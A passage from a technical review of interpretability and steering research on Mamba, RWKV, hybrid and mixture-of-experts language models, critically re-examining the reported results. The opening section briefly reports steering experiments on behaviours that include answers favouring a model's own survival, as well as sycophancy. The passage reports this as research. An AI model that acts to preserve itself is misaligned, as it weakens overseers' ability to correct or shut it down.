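In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) made the first matched comparison, between a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM-3B, a transformer of about the same size. Both models were trained on the same text collection, SlimPajama, and the researchers fine-tuned both for chat. They then built average-difference steering vectors for seven behaviours and added them to the residual stream with multipliers between −3 and 3.

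The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba, for answers that favour the model's own survival, and about 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed in either model. The gap between 0.15 and 0.2 is weak evidence that transformers are easier to steer, because the two figures concern different behaviours, each is the best result over all layers, and Paulo and colleagues did not match the doses. The experiment controls well for data and size, and it shows that the same method has a modest effect in both architectures.

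They also compared RWKV-v5, another recurrent language model, with Llama 2 at about 7 billion parameters. Steering had smaller effects in RWKV for some behaviours, but those effects varied less across layers and multipliers. This pair did not share training data, so the difference is harder to attribute to recurrence.

Paulo and colleagues next took the average difference between recurrent states, instead of residual vectors, and added it to the state. This also changed behaviour in both recurrent models. Steering both the residual stream and the state usually had slightly more effect than steering one, but less than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers suggest that steering the residual stream already changes the state, so a second edit to the state is partly redundant.

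The scale of measurement could produce the same pattern. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 70%, and each edit adds 1 to its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Either edit alone raises the probability to 86%, a gain of 16 points. Both together raise it to 94.5%, a gain of 24.5 points, which is less than the sum of the separate gains even though the effects on the score add up. Comparing the scores would show whether the edits overlap.

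One practical advantage of state steering is that it can work when its vector is added only once, whereas ordinary steering adds its vector at every token. Paulo and colleagues added a "use French" vector to RWKV's state at the last token before its response, and the model wrote its story about dogs in French. They give only a few such examples, though, and no success rate.

### Reading concepts from the state

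Wang and Reid studied what the state contains, using the Jacobian lens, a tool that Gurnee and colleagues introduced for transformers in 2026. The lens translates an activation into words according to how it would affect the model's later output. Let $Z$ be the model's final residual vectors, summed over the tokens of a prompt. The lenses for a residual vector $h_t$ and a state $s_t$ are the average derivatives

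$$J^h = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial h_t}\right], \qquad J^s = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_t}\right],$$

taken over 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Multiplying a state by $J^s$ gives a vector in the coordinates of the final residual stream, which the model's own output matrix turns into a ranking of tokens. The lens needs no labelled examples of concepts.

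The state's derivative has two parts, because a state affects both the block's current output and its next state. If $r_t$ is the effect through the current output, the full effect $g_t$ is

$$g_t = r_t + g_{t+1} A_{t+1},$$

which one computes backwards from the last token. Take a state with a single coordinate that keeps 90% of its value at each step, and let $r_t = 1$ at each of three tokens. The full effects are 1 at the last token, 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 at the one before, and 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 at the first. A lens that ignored future states would assign 1 to all three. Wang and Reid built this simpler lens too, as a control.

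They tested the lenses on prompts with a known intermediate concept. For example, to complete "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", a model may first represent Seattle. They converted the best rank that the lens gave the concept in any block into a score, which is 1 if the concept always comes first, about 0.5 for a best rank of 10, and 0 if the concept never reaches the top 100. The table gives the results for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2.

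| Task | Residual stream | State | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual mapping | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

Shuffling the state's coordinates before applying the lens reduced the first state score from 0.557 to 0.021, so the size of the state alone does not explain the result. For poetry, the shuffled state still scored 0.049, about half the unshuffled score, so there is little evidence that the lens recovers the intermediate concepts there.

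The state also beat the residual stream on five of the six tasks in Mamba-1 and in the standard version of Mamba-3, and on four in a second version of Mamba-3. The sum of the two readouts beat the residual stream alone on at least five tasks in every model. The state and the residual stream therefore hold partly different information, at least as far as these lenses can measure.

The Space Needle prompt shows one difference between the state and the residual stream. In one block of Mamba-2, the state lens ranks "Seattle" first from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 in every block over the words "its northern border", then returns at the last token. But the state does not always keep the concept. In a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" appears late in the residual stream and never reaches the state's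 top 100, yet the model answers correctly.

Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words appeared among the lens's top five tokens in any block. Near the end of the list, the state lens recovered an average of 7.5 words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2 and 5.9 in Mamba-3, compared with 2.1 from the residual stream of Pythia-2.8B, a transformer. Pythia can also attend to its stored record of every earlier token, which the lens does not read, so its lower count does not show that it retains less. The count also depends on how many blocks are read. Mamba-1's count rose from 0.3 with a small sample of blocks to 7.5 with all 63 available blocks.

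### From reading a concept to changing an answer

To replace one concept with another, Wang and Reid took the lens directions $a$ for the original and $b$ for the replacement, both of length one, and changed the activation $x$ to

$$x + |x \cdot a|\,(b - a) .$$

Without the absolute value, the formula would push away from the replacement whenever $x \cdot a$ is negative. They made this edit at every token of the prompt, in blocks across the middle half of the network.

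In the simpler test, the model had to name a member of a category, such as a country. An edit meant to change "Canada" to "Brazil" succeeded if "Brazil" entered the top five next tokens. In the harder test, the model had to use the replacement to answer a question. If the edit changed an elephant to a snake in a question about noses, the correct answer became "tongue", not "snake". Nemotron 3.5 is the hybrid model, which combines Mamba-2 layers with attention and experts.

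| Model | Names the replacement: state edit | Both edits | Correct new answer out of 90: residual edit | State edit | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 65% | 96% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Mamba-2 | 77% | 99% | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Mamba-3 | 91% | 93% | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 79% | 100% | 16 | 5 | 1 |

Random edits of the same size to the state made the model name the replacement in fewer than 3% of trials, so the lens directions matter. But making a model say a word is far easier than making it reason with the corresponding concept. This gap is not specific to recurrent models. Editing Pythia's residual stream put the replacement in the top five in 75% of trials but gave the correct new answer in only 2 of 90.

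Most surprisingly, editing Mamba-3's state alone produced the correct new answer in 16 of 90 trials, while editing the state and the residual stream together never did. One of the 16 would have counted as a success without any edit. In the elephant example, the state edit gave "tongue" and the joint edit gave "snake". The model output the replacement itself in 74 of the 90 trials under the joint edit and in 63 when only the residual stream was edited, which also never produced the correct answer. A plausible explanation is that the residual edit promotes the word "snake" so strongly that it overrides what the model computes from the state, though Wang and Reid caution that the mechanism cannot be identified from the outputs.

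The interference also depends on the formula. Without the absolute value, the state edit succeeded 12 times in Mamba-3, the residual edit 3 times and both together 14 times. A third formula, which exchanges the amounts of the two concepts, made Mamba-2 name the replacement in only 1 of 335 trials when applied to the state, compared with 258 for the formula above. An exchange can reduce the amount of the replacement if the activation already contains more of it than of the original concept. A failed edit is therefore poor evidence that a concept is inaccessible. The formulas make edits of different sizes, so these comparisons do not show which is more efficient.

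Wang and Reid ablated up to ten of the most active lens directions from Mamba-2's state at every token, in 33 blocks. All 37 previously correct answers stayed correct, while the same procedure in the residual stream left 22 correct. Mamba-2 may not use the readable concepts in its state to answer these questions, or it may have another copy of them.

Wang and Reid warn that comparing these models does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the models also differ in training data, size, tokeniser, numerical precision and competence. Without any edit, Pythia answered 19 of the 90 original questions correctly, Mamba-3 answered 27 and Nemotron 49, so some failures may simply reflect weak models. The Mamba models also differ from one another. In Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, a single residual coordinate was typically more than a hundred times as large as the median coordinate, and removing it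 changed every correct answer. Removing the largest coordinate in Mamba-1 left 22 of 27 answers correct.

### Editing facts in Mamba

Weight edits also require choosing where to intervene. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) rewrote facts by changing an MLP matrix, and found that this worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Mamba has no separate MLP, since each block both moves information between tokens and transforms it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) applied the approach to Mamba, using activation patching to look for where the model recalls facts.

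A simplified Mamba block shows what is at stake in the choice of matrix. The block reads the residual vector $h$ through one matrix and writes back through another:

$$x = W_{\text{in}}\, h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + W_{\text{out}}\,(y \odot g),$$

where $x$ feeds the convolution and the state, $y$ is what the block reads from its state, $g$ is a gate that scales each coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. An edit to $W_{\text{out}}$ changes what the block adds to the residual stream but leaves the block's own state alone. An edit to $W_{\text{in}}$ changes what enters the state, so a change made at the subject can still act when the model answers several tokens later. It can also affect other text in between. Even the $W_{\text{out}}$ edit will reach the states of later blocks, which read from the residual stream.

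In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue that Mamba stores facts in relatively few, overlapping subspaces. They ablated the parts they associated with factual knowledge in Mamba-130M and GPT-2 Small, then measured perplexity on nine kinds of fact. Perplexity rose for all nine in Mamba but fell for seven in GPT-2. The 394.1% rise they report for Mamba is for only one kind of fact, the network that first broadcast a programme. Across all nine kinds, the average rise is about 198% and the median 128%.

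The ablated parts may also be too large to count as a store of facts. In an example about the capital of France, the sets of coordinates that Mohan and colleagues identified for different facts shared about 745 of the 768 coordinates in Mamba's first layer. Sets for facts of the same kind overlapped no more than sets for facts of different kinds. The damage from removing nearly a whole layer is weak evidence about whether one could edit a single fact.

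### Amplifying a bottleneck

Mohan and colleagues claim that too much information passes through a narrow part of Mamba, and that amplifying this part improves the model. They located the bottleneck in layer 20 of Mamba-130M's 24, where a measure of how widely the layer spreads its computation rose sharply. They then found 668 coordinates in that layer that varied strongly with the input, and set each to zero in turn. For 435 of them, this lowered next-token accuracy by at least 2%, and the researchers multiplied these by five. Another 155 had little effect when zeroed, and they multiplied these by two.

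The edit raised scores by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, without tuning for individual benchmarks. In Mamba-130M, accuracy at finding a sentence hidden in a longer text rose from 84% to 92%. The edit changes 590 of 768 coordinates, but it takes little compute and needs no training.

The evidence for the proposed explanation is weaker. Mohan and colleagues compared layers on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Amplifying layer 20 left accuracy at 72.5%, the same as without steering, while amplifying any of the four neighbouring layers they tried lowered it to between 59% and 69%. This shows that amplifying layer 20 did no harm on this test, but not that it helped. In a separate test, removing layer 20's activations raised accuracy from 63.5% to 77%. If both amplifying and removing a layer can help, a shortage of signal through that layer cannot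 fully explain the effect.

Some of the benchmark scores are also hard to interpret. The researchers cut inputs to 256 tokens on LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, and even the unmodified 130-million-parameter Mamba scored 100%. They then trained a redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, which did better on long-context tests. But the redesign changed seven parts of the architecture at once, so the improvement does not show that the bottleneck was responsible.

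### Do Mamba and transformers learn the same features?

If the two architectures learn the same features, researchers might be able to reuse what they have learned about editing transformers. Published estimates of the similarity seem to disagree widely. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) found most features similar. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a transformer's. Mohan and colleagues state that only 5% are transferable.

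| Study | Models | What the number measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mamba-130M, Pythia-160M | Average correlation of a Pythia feature with its best match in Mamba | 0.74 |
| Nagaraj and colleagues | Mamba-130M, Pythia-70M | Share of Mamba features whose best overlap with a Pythia feature exceeds 0.35 | 99.98% |
| Mohan and colleagues | Mamba-130M, GPT-2 Small (124M) | Share of "transferable" features, with no stated criterion | 5% |

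Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every block of Pythia and Mamba, which had learned from the same text. They ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most strongly. These correlations averaged 0.74. As baselines, they matched Pythia to a copy trained from a different random seed, which gave 0.76, and matched two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model, which gave 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did.

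The true drop in feature similarity between architectures may be a little larger, because Mamba has twice as many blocks as Pythia, which gave each Pythia feature twice as many candidates to match in Mamba as in the other Pythia model. The near-perfect matches were mostly simple features, such as ones that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Individual neurons hardly matched at all, so an edit meant to transfer between models would have to target learned directions.

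Nagaraj and colleagues ignored the strength of activations and recorded only whether each feature was active on each of 10 million tokens. For a Mamba feature active on the set of tokens $M$ and a Pythia feature active on $P$, the overlap is

$$J = \frac{|M \cap P|}{|M \cup P|} .$$

The researchers took the best overlap for each of 12,288 features from Mamba's middle layer. The overlaps ranged from 0.234 to 0.412, and 12,285 were above 0.35, the threshold for "aligned". If two features are active equally often, an overlap of 0.35 means they share only about half their active tokens. The researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results, and no features would have counted as aligned at a threshold of 0.42.

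An overlap of 0.35 could also arise without any similarity in meaning. If a Pythia feature is active on every token, its overlap with a Mamba feature is simply the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature is active. Mamba features that are active on 35 to 41% of tokens would then all count as aligned, whatever they respond to. No feature scored above 0.412, which is suspicious because Wang and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 for more than 30% of Pythia's features. A baseline from random pairs would test this explanation, but Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have none. Their Pythia dictionary was also nearly three times as large as their Mamba dictionary, so every Mamba feature had more chances of a match.

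The 5% figure comes from one sentence in an appendix, which does not define "transferable". The same passage gives an activation similarity of 0.78 and a functional similarity of 0.23 between Mamba's circuits and the transformer's. These figures suggest that features can be active on similar inputs but do different things. For instance, two models may each have a feature for the word "an", but only one uses it to choose the next word.

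The three numbers are therefore compatible, since an average correlation of 0.74 could occur with almost any share of features above a low threshold. Neither statistic measures whether an edit would transfer. The best evidence, the comparison by Wang and colleagues, supports broad similarity between the residual streams of two small models. A better test would ablate matched features in both models on the same text and compare the changes in their predictions, with random pairs and a second Pythia model as baselines. Both SAE comparisons also left out the recurrent state, where Mamba would be most likely to have features with no transformer counterpart.

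The right place to edit may differ even when a transformer and a state-space model compute the same thing. Wang and colleagues traced how Mamba predicts B after A when "A B" appeared earlier, a task transformers do with induction heads. The state in layer 17 mattered most for this prediction. The convolution combined A and B and wrote them into the state one token after B, so an edit to the state at B would come one token too early.

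### Hybrid models divide the work

Hybrid models allow a cleaner test of architecture because their attention and recurrent layers are trained together on the same data. Michalak and Abreu (2025, *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*) tested two sizes of RecurrentGemma and a Jamba model on retrieving a given piece of information from a longer text. Removing attention reduced accuracy to 0%, and the recurrent layers did not compensate, even with better prompts. Keeping only 15% of the attention heads preserved nearly perfect retrieval and 84% of the performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

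*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) reports a more selective ablation in Zamba2-7B. Stopping nine attention heads from collecting information at the last token cut MMLU accuracy from 64.3% to 34.9% (guessing gives 25%), while accuracy on tasks that test knowledge stayed at 70%. These heads seem to matter for using information in the prompt rather than for recalling facts, so a low MMLU score after an edit does not prove that the model lost knowledge.

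In some hybrids, the designers create much of this division themselves. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a model built from Llama-3.2-1B by keeping the 20 attention heads that mattered most for retrieval and converting the other 492 into state-space heads. After training, removing any one of 11 of the 20 attention heads reduced retrieval accuracy to below 70%, while the same was true of only 5 of the 492 state-space heads. Removing heads one at a time could miss state-space heads that compensate for each other.

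The attention heads are therefore a better target than the recurrent state for an edit meant to stop a hybrid model from copying something out of its prompt. These ablations show that retrieval needs attention, but they do not show that some other ability needs only the recurrent layers, so they do not establish a double dissociation.

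## Mixture-of-experts models: routing as a boundary between modules

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router sends each token to only a few of a layer's experts. If each expert had one recognisable job, a developer could remove an ability by switching off the experts responsible for it, without changing how the model processes text that never reaches them.

### One token through the layer

The router multiplies the token's vector $h$ by a matrix, which gives each expert $e$ a score $g_e$. In a common version, the layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores, turns those scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the weighted outputs $E_e(h)$:

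$$y = \sum_{e \in \text{top-}k} \alpha_e\, E_e(h), \qquad \alpha_e = \frac{\exp(g_e)}{\sum_{j \in \text{top-}k} \exp(g_j)} .$$

Suppose $k = 2$ and four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. The top two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If their outputs are (3, 0) and (1, 2), the layer adds about (2.46, 0.54) to the residual stream. An experimenter can switch off the top expert by zeroing its output or by masking its score before the selection. Zeroing leaves (0.27, 0.54). Masking brings in the expert that scored 0.5, so it shows what the model loses when another expert can replace the top one.

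Separate wiring, specialised function and a specific effect when switched off are three different properties of experts. The wiring is separate by design, since two experts in a layer share no weights, although they write to the same residual coordinates and rely on the same attention layers. Specialisation depends on what the router and the experts learn. Only an intervention can establish that switching off an expert has a specific effect, because another expert may perform the same function, or one expert may perform several.

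### Are neurons inside experts less mixed?

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones, which use the whole MLP for every token. They matched models by the number of parameters active per token, within a family where possible. For each of 58 concepts, such as verbs, LaTeX fractions or Python imports, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them with the concept. They ranked neurons by how much their average activation differed between the two halves, then trained a linear probe on the top $k$ neurons, with $k$ from 1 to 64. If a probe on one neuron does about as well as a probe on 64, that neuron is largely dedicated to the concept.

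With one neuron, the experts often reached nearly perfect F1 scores, while the dense models did much worse. The gap shrank as $k$ grew. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, also beat the dense OLMo-7B, so total size does not explain the result. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth.

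However, the probing method gives mixture-of-experts models some advantages. Herbst and colleagues kept the best layer for each concept and, in these models, also the best expert.

| Model | Experts per layer (active) | Neurons per expert or MLP | Experts or MLPs searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dense | 11,008 | 32 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 (8) | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-4B | Dense | 9,728 | 36 |
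| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 (8) | 768 | 6,144 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 (2) | 14,336 | 256 |

They also probed each expert only on the tokens the router sent it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B that is about 310 of the 5,000 tokens on average, with 78 of those used for testing, so the best score among 6,144 experts could be partly luck. The router may also have already separated many of the tokens that contain the concept from those that don't. If 95% of an expert's tokens contain the concept, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.67 on balanced data. Unless one rebalances the classes after this filtering, a high score can reflect the router's choice of tokens rather than a clean neuron.

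Herbst and colleagues then had a language model label whole experts, such as one that closes LaTeX brackets. Most labels predicted an expert's activity with an F1 above 0.8. They tested 30 labels on new sentences written to trigger the labelled expert, and the router usually selected it. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time, which is no better than chance because OLMoE leaves each expert out for 87.5% of tokens on average. The router still selected experts more often on their own sentences than on those written for others, which supports the labels. However, the test measured how much each expert contributed to the expected word and did not remove any expert.

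### Superposition in a toy mixture

Routing might reduce superposition because features that go to different experts cannot interfere with each other. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 independent features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. A dense network had all 20 dimensions in one layer. The mixtures divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts, with 1, 2 and 5 active at a time. For expert $e$ with weights $W^e$ and $m$ dimensions, the measure of superposition was

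$$\text{features per dimension} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_e p_e\, \frac{\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2}{m},$$

where $p_e$ describes how much the network uses the expert. The dense network had the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the number of experts rose.

Part of that trend may come from the formula. Chaudhari and colleagues describe $p_e$ both as the probability of using an expert, which sums to $k$ over all experts, and as the expert's average weight in the output, which sums to one. With the second definition, dividing by $k$ would halve the score of the 10-expert network and cut that of the 20-expert network to a fifth. The 4-expert network has $k = 1$, so its advantage over the dense network does not depend on which definition is used.

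The mixture-of-experts network had less superposition than the dense network, but it reconstructed its inputs less well at every level of feature sparsity, apparently because it stored fewer features. The experts also did not reliably specialise on their own. With ordinary random initialisation, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature without overlap. This fell to 335 when the researchers initialised the router with a set of features for each expert.

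These results are consistent with the probing study but do not explain it. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature monosemantic if its direction overlaps little with others, whether or not it aligns with a neuron. Their hidden layers have no activation function that would favour aligning features with single neurons. Their inputs were synthetic and their networks had no attention. The networks also often had only one active expert, whereas most of the language models above use between four and eight.

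### Experts that write a single direction

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, went further and intervened on experts. They trained language models with about 80 million parameters and 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert reads one direction $d_i$ and writes one direction $u_i$:

$$\Delta h = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} \alpha_i\, u_i\, \text{SiLU}(d_i \cdot h),$$

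where SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. Such an expert is a single MLP neuron with a router weight attached. Its label comes from the words that $u_i$ promotes. Ternovtsii and Bilak call these experts monosemantic by construction, but in their own inspection only 15% had ten top words from one clear category, and 65% were moderately polysemantic. One direction can promote several unrelated kinds of word.

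The router in these models gives each expert a position in a 64-dimensional space and chooses the experts nearest to the token. To steer the model, the researchers moved tokens towards a chosen expert. Steering towards an expert for time words such as "before" and "earlier" raised the total probability of time words on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. Steering towards an expert for places raised the probability of place words on 90% of 39 prompts, with a median increase of 56%. Models with an ordinary linear router responded about as strongly, so steering does not depend on the router's geometric design.

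They also blocked single experts on prompts that suited them.

| Blocked expert | Change in probability of its words | KL divergence of all predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% | 0.139 |
| Places | −23.2% | 0.512 |
| Numbers | −0.0% | 0.000 |
| Connectives such as "moreover" | −0.4% | 0.000 |

The last two had no effect because the router rarely chose those experts on the test prompts. Blocking a random expert changed nothing either, but this is a weak control, since the router selects at most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer. A better control would be to block a different expert that the router had selected.

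The KL divergences suggest that the effects were less specific than the first column implies. If place words start with half the probability, moving 23% of that evenly to the other words gives a divergence of only about 0.03. Most of the 0.512 probably comes from probability shifting among individual words within the category or outside it.

Rewriting the place expert's output direction gave cleaner results. It cut the probability of place words by 45.8% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on control prompts. Routing works as a boundary here because an edit inside an expert can't act on tokens that the router sends elsewhere, whereas an edit to a dense matrix can reach every token. A harder test would use unrelated prompts for which the router still selects the place expert.

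### Removing experts from large models

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether groups of experts form modules in Command A+. The model has 218 billion parameters and uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, plus one that is always on. For each of six domains, they chose the 16 experts the router favoured most, fixed the choice in advance, and masked them. They counted a group as a module if masking it did more damage than masking random experts and the worst damage to a related domain was at most a third of the damage to the target domain. The table gives the rise in loss per token, in nats. The last column applies the rule strictly, using confidence intervals.

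| Domain | Rise in its own loss | Upper range for random experts | Largest rise in a related domain | Module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | No |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | No |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) | No |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | No |

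Only Arabic passed, and it did so again at full numerical precision. But the count of one in six understates how specialised the experts are. Removing the Spanish experts raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43, which is within the range for random experts, so it does not show that the Spanish experts have a particular role in Arabic. Removing either the Arabic or the Spanish group damaged that group's own language far more than the other, which is a double dissociation. The strict rule is better suited to deciding whether a group is a safe target for an edit.

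The choice of experts may also have made the modules less distinct. Each group appears to consist of the same 16 expert numbers masked in every layer, but expert 30 in one layer has no connection with expert 30 in the next. Choosing experts separately in each layer might give cleaner results.

How specific a group looks also depends on the measure. The mathematics group looks fairly specific in the table, but masking it lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and by 11 on a general exam. These figures come from only 25 and 80 questions, respectively.

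How much the router uses an expert poorly predicts the damage from removing it. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ranked the active experts at a token by four statistics, including how often the router selects them, and zeroed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked one. None of the statistics reliably predicted which removal would do more damage in any of five layers across three models. They also removed several experts at once in six OLMoE layers. Removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.09 nats on average in each of the five layers among the first ten, and by 0.43 in the last layer. They attribute the small increases to redundancy among experts. The residual stream also carries a token past a damaged layer, so a dense model might tolerate the loss of an early MLP at one token just as well.

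### Tokens, mixed roles and experts for every domain

An expert that seems to specialise in a subject may only respond to that subject's vocabulary. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that the router is a linear map, so it must give similar scores to tokens with similar hidden states. Early hidden states depend mostly on the token itself and later ones more on context. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, "apple" goes to much the same experts in everyday text and in code, but the overlap is smaller in later layers. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that "bank" shared only 14% of its experts between a river and a financial context, so token identity isn't the whole explanation. The Arabic result is consistent with either explanation, because Arabic has its own script and routing by token would also separate it. But Chinese also has its own script,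 and its experts were much less specific.

Many experts also have several unrelated roles. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) grouped SAE features by meaning into about 50 clusters and took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection. These 20 features fell into 11 clusters on average, compared with about 17 for random features and one if every expert had a single subject. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. It split each feature of a layer's output into the shares that different experts supply. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 85% of features had one or two experts that each supplied at least a fifth. Of the features that one expert dominated, about 87% concerned Java, while another expert combined algorithms with physical exercise.

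The two studies looked at different things, and an expert can respond to varied inputs while still producing a narrow range of outputs. Lasy and colleagues also studied models with 32 and 64 experts per layer, so each expert had more to cover than in a layer of 128. Zhuo and colleagues leave open whether removing an expert mainly affects the features it dominates.

If domains don't line up with experts, individual neurons may be better targets for intervention than whole experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most in each domain. These sets overlapped by 58 to 74% between two samples of the same domain, but by 15 to 24% between different domains. The neurons were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also held neurons for other domains, which would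 explain why removing whole experts harms other domains too.

Some experts seem to serve every domain. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the most-used experts across nine groups of exam subjects in three models. The average overlap was 0.87, where 1 means identical sets. But the paper recorded routing at the last token of each question, so if the questions end with the same words, that alone could explain much of the overlap. Widely shared experts are also not necessarily essential. In Command A+, masking up to 32 of the most widely shared experts lowered exam accuracy by only about 11 points, with no sudden collapse.

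### Routing or sparsity?

Routing gives different tokens different weights and leaves most neurons inactive. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating these effects. They trained dense models, standard mixtures, and mixtures in which each of 768 experts writes to its own residual coordinate. A language model then described what activates each coordinate of the layer's output. The readability score measures how much better a description fits its own coordinate than another coordinate.

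| Model | Readability | After a random rotation | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.375 | 0.375 | 2.452 |
| Standard mixture | 0.268 | 0.289 | 2.220 |
| Private coordinates | 0.523 | 0.384 | 2.417 |

Routing alone did not make the output more readable than a dense model's. This is compatible with Herbst and colleagues' results, because they probed neurons inside the experts, before the outputs mix. In a smaller task with 32 known hidden causes, both kinds of mixture routed inputs by cause about equally well, but removing part of the output affected fewer causes when experts had private coordinates. An expert can therefore specialise without providing a separate target for intervention in the residual stream.

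Private coordinates also make the output sparse, since only 38 of the 768 coordinates receive a value at a given token. The higher readability could come from this sparsity rather than from the separation between experts. A dense model that keeps only its 38 largest outputs would test this.

Removing readable coordinates did not always have a specific effect either. After "A right angle is 90", removing four coordinates lowered the score of "degrees" by 1.79, compared with less than 0.15 for most random sets. Yet the word's probability fell only from 71.5% to 67%. It would have fallen to about 30% if other words had kept their scores, so the removal must have lowered the scores of competing words almost as much.

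The same uncertainty affects the other studies. The single-direction experts amount to an MLP in which only a few neurons are active at once, and Ternovtsii and Bilak did not compare them with a dense model with equally sparse activity. Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B differ in expert size and training as well as in the share of experts they use. Dense transformers also contain small neuron groups with fairly specific effects, so such groups can form without routing.

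## Training the same architecture to be more modular

Networks compared across architectures usually also differ in data, size or optimiser. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the architecture fixed and changing only the training. Dropout, for example, made the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer less class-specific.

A training method may make ablations more damaging or more specific for several reasons. It may create modules by giving separate components to functions that would otherwise share them. It may expose modules that an ordinary network also has, for instance by aligning an existing direction with a single neuron. Or it may only remove backups, so that ablating a component does more damage even though the functions are no better separated.

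### A loss at every layer

Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, tried to prevent backup computation, or the Hydra effect, during training. A transformer's loss normally depends only on its final prediction, so several layers can end up doing the same work. Kerce made every layer predict the next token $y$. With $L$ layers and $z^{(\ell)}$ for the token scores read out after layer $\ell$, the loss is

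$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(z^{(L-1)}, y) + \lambda \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-2} \frac{\ell+1}{L}\, \text{CE}(z^{(\ell)}, y),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss. With six layers and $\lambda = 0.1$, the five extra terms together have a quarter of the weight of the final one.

The control model had the same architecture, data and settings but was trained with only the final loss, so the comparison isolates the effect of the extra losses. Both models had six attention heads per layer, a learned gate on each head, and a separate copy of the token embedding that no layer could change. The result may therefore not carry over to ordinary transformers.

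Kerce zeroed two heads at a time and measured the percentage-point change in the probability of the right answer. In Winograd cases, working out what a pronoun refers to requires general knowledge.

| Task | Cases | Per-layer loss | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | −11.4 | −2.1 |
| Gender of pronouns | 16 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| Winograd | 50 | +1.15 | +0.05 |

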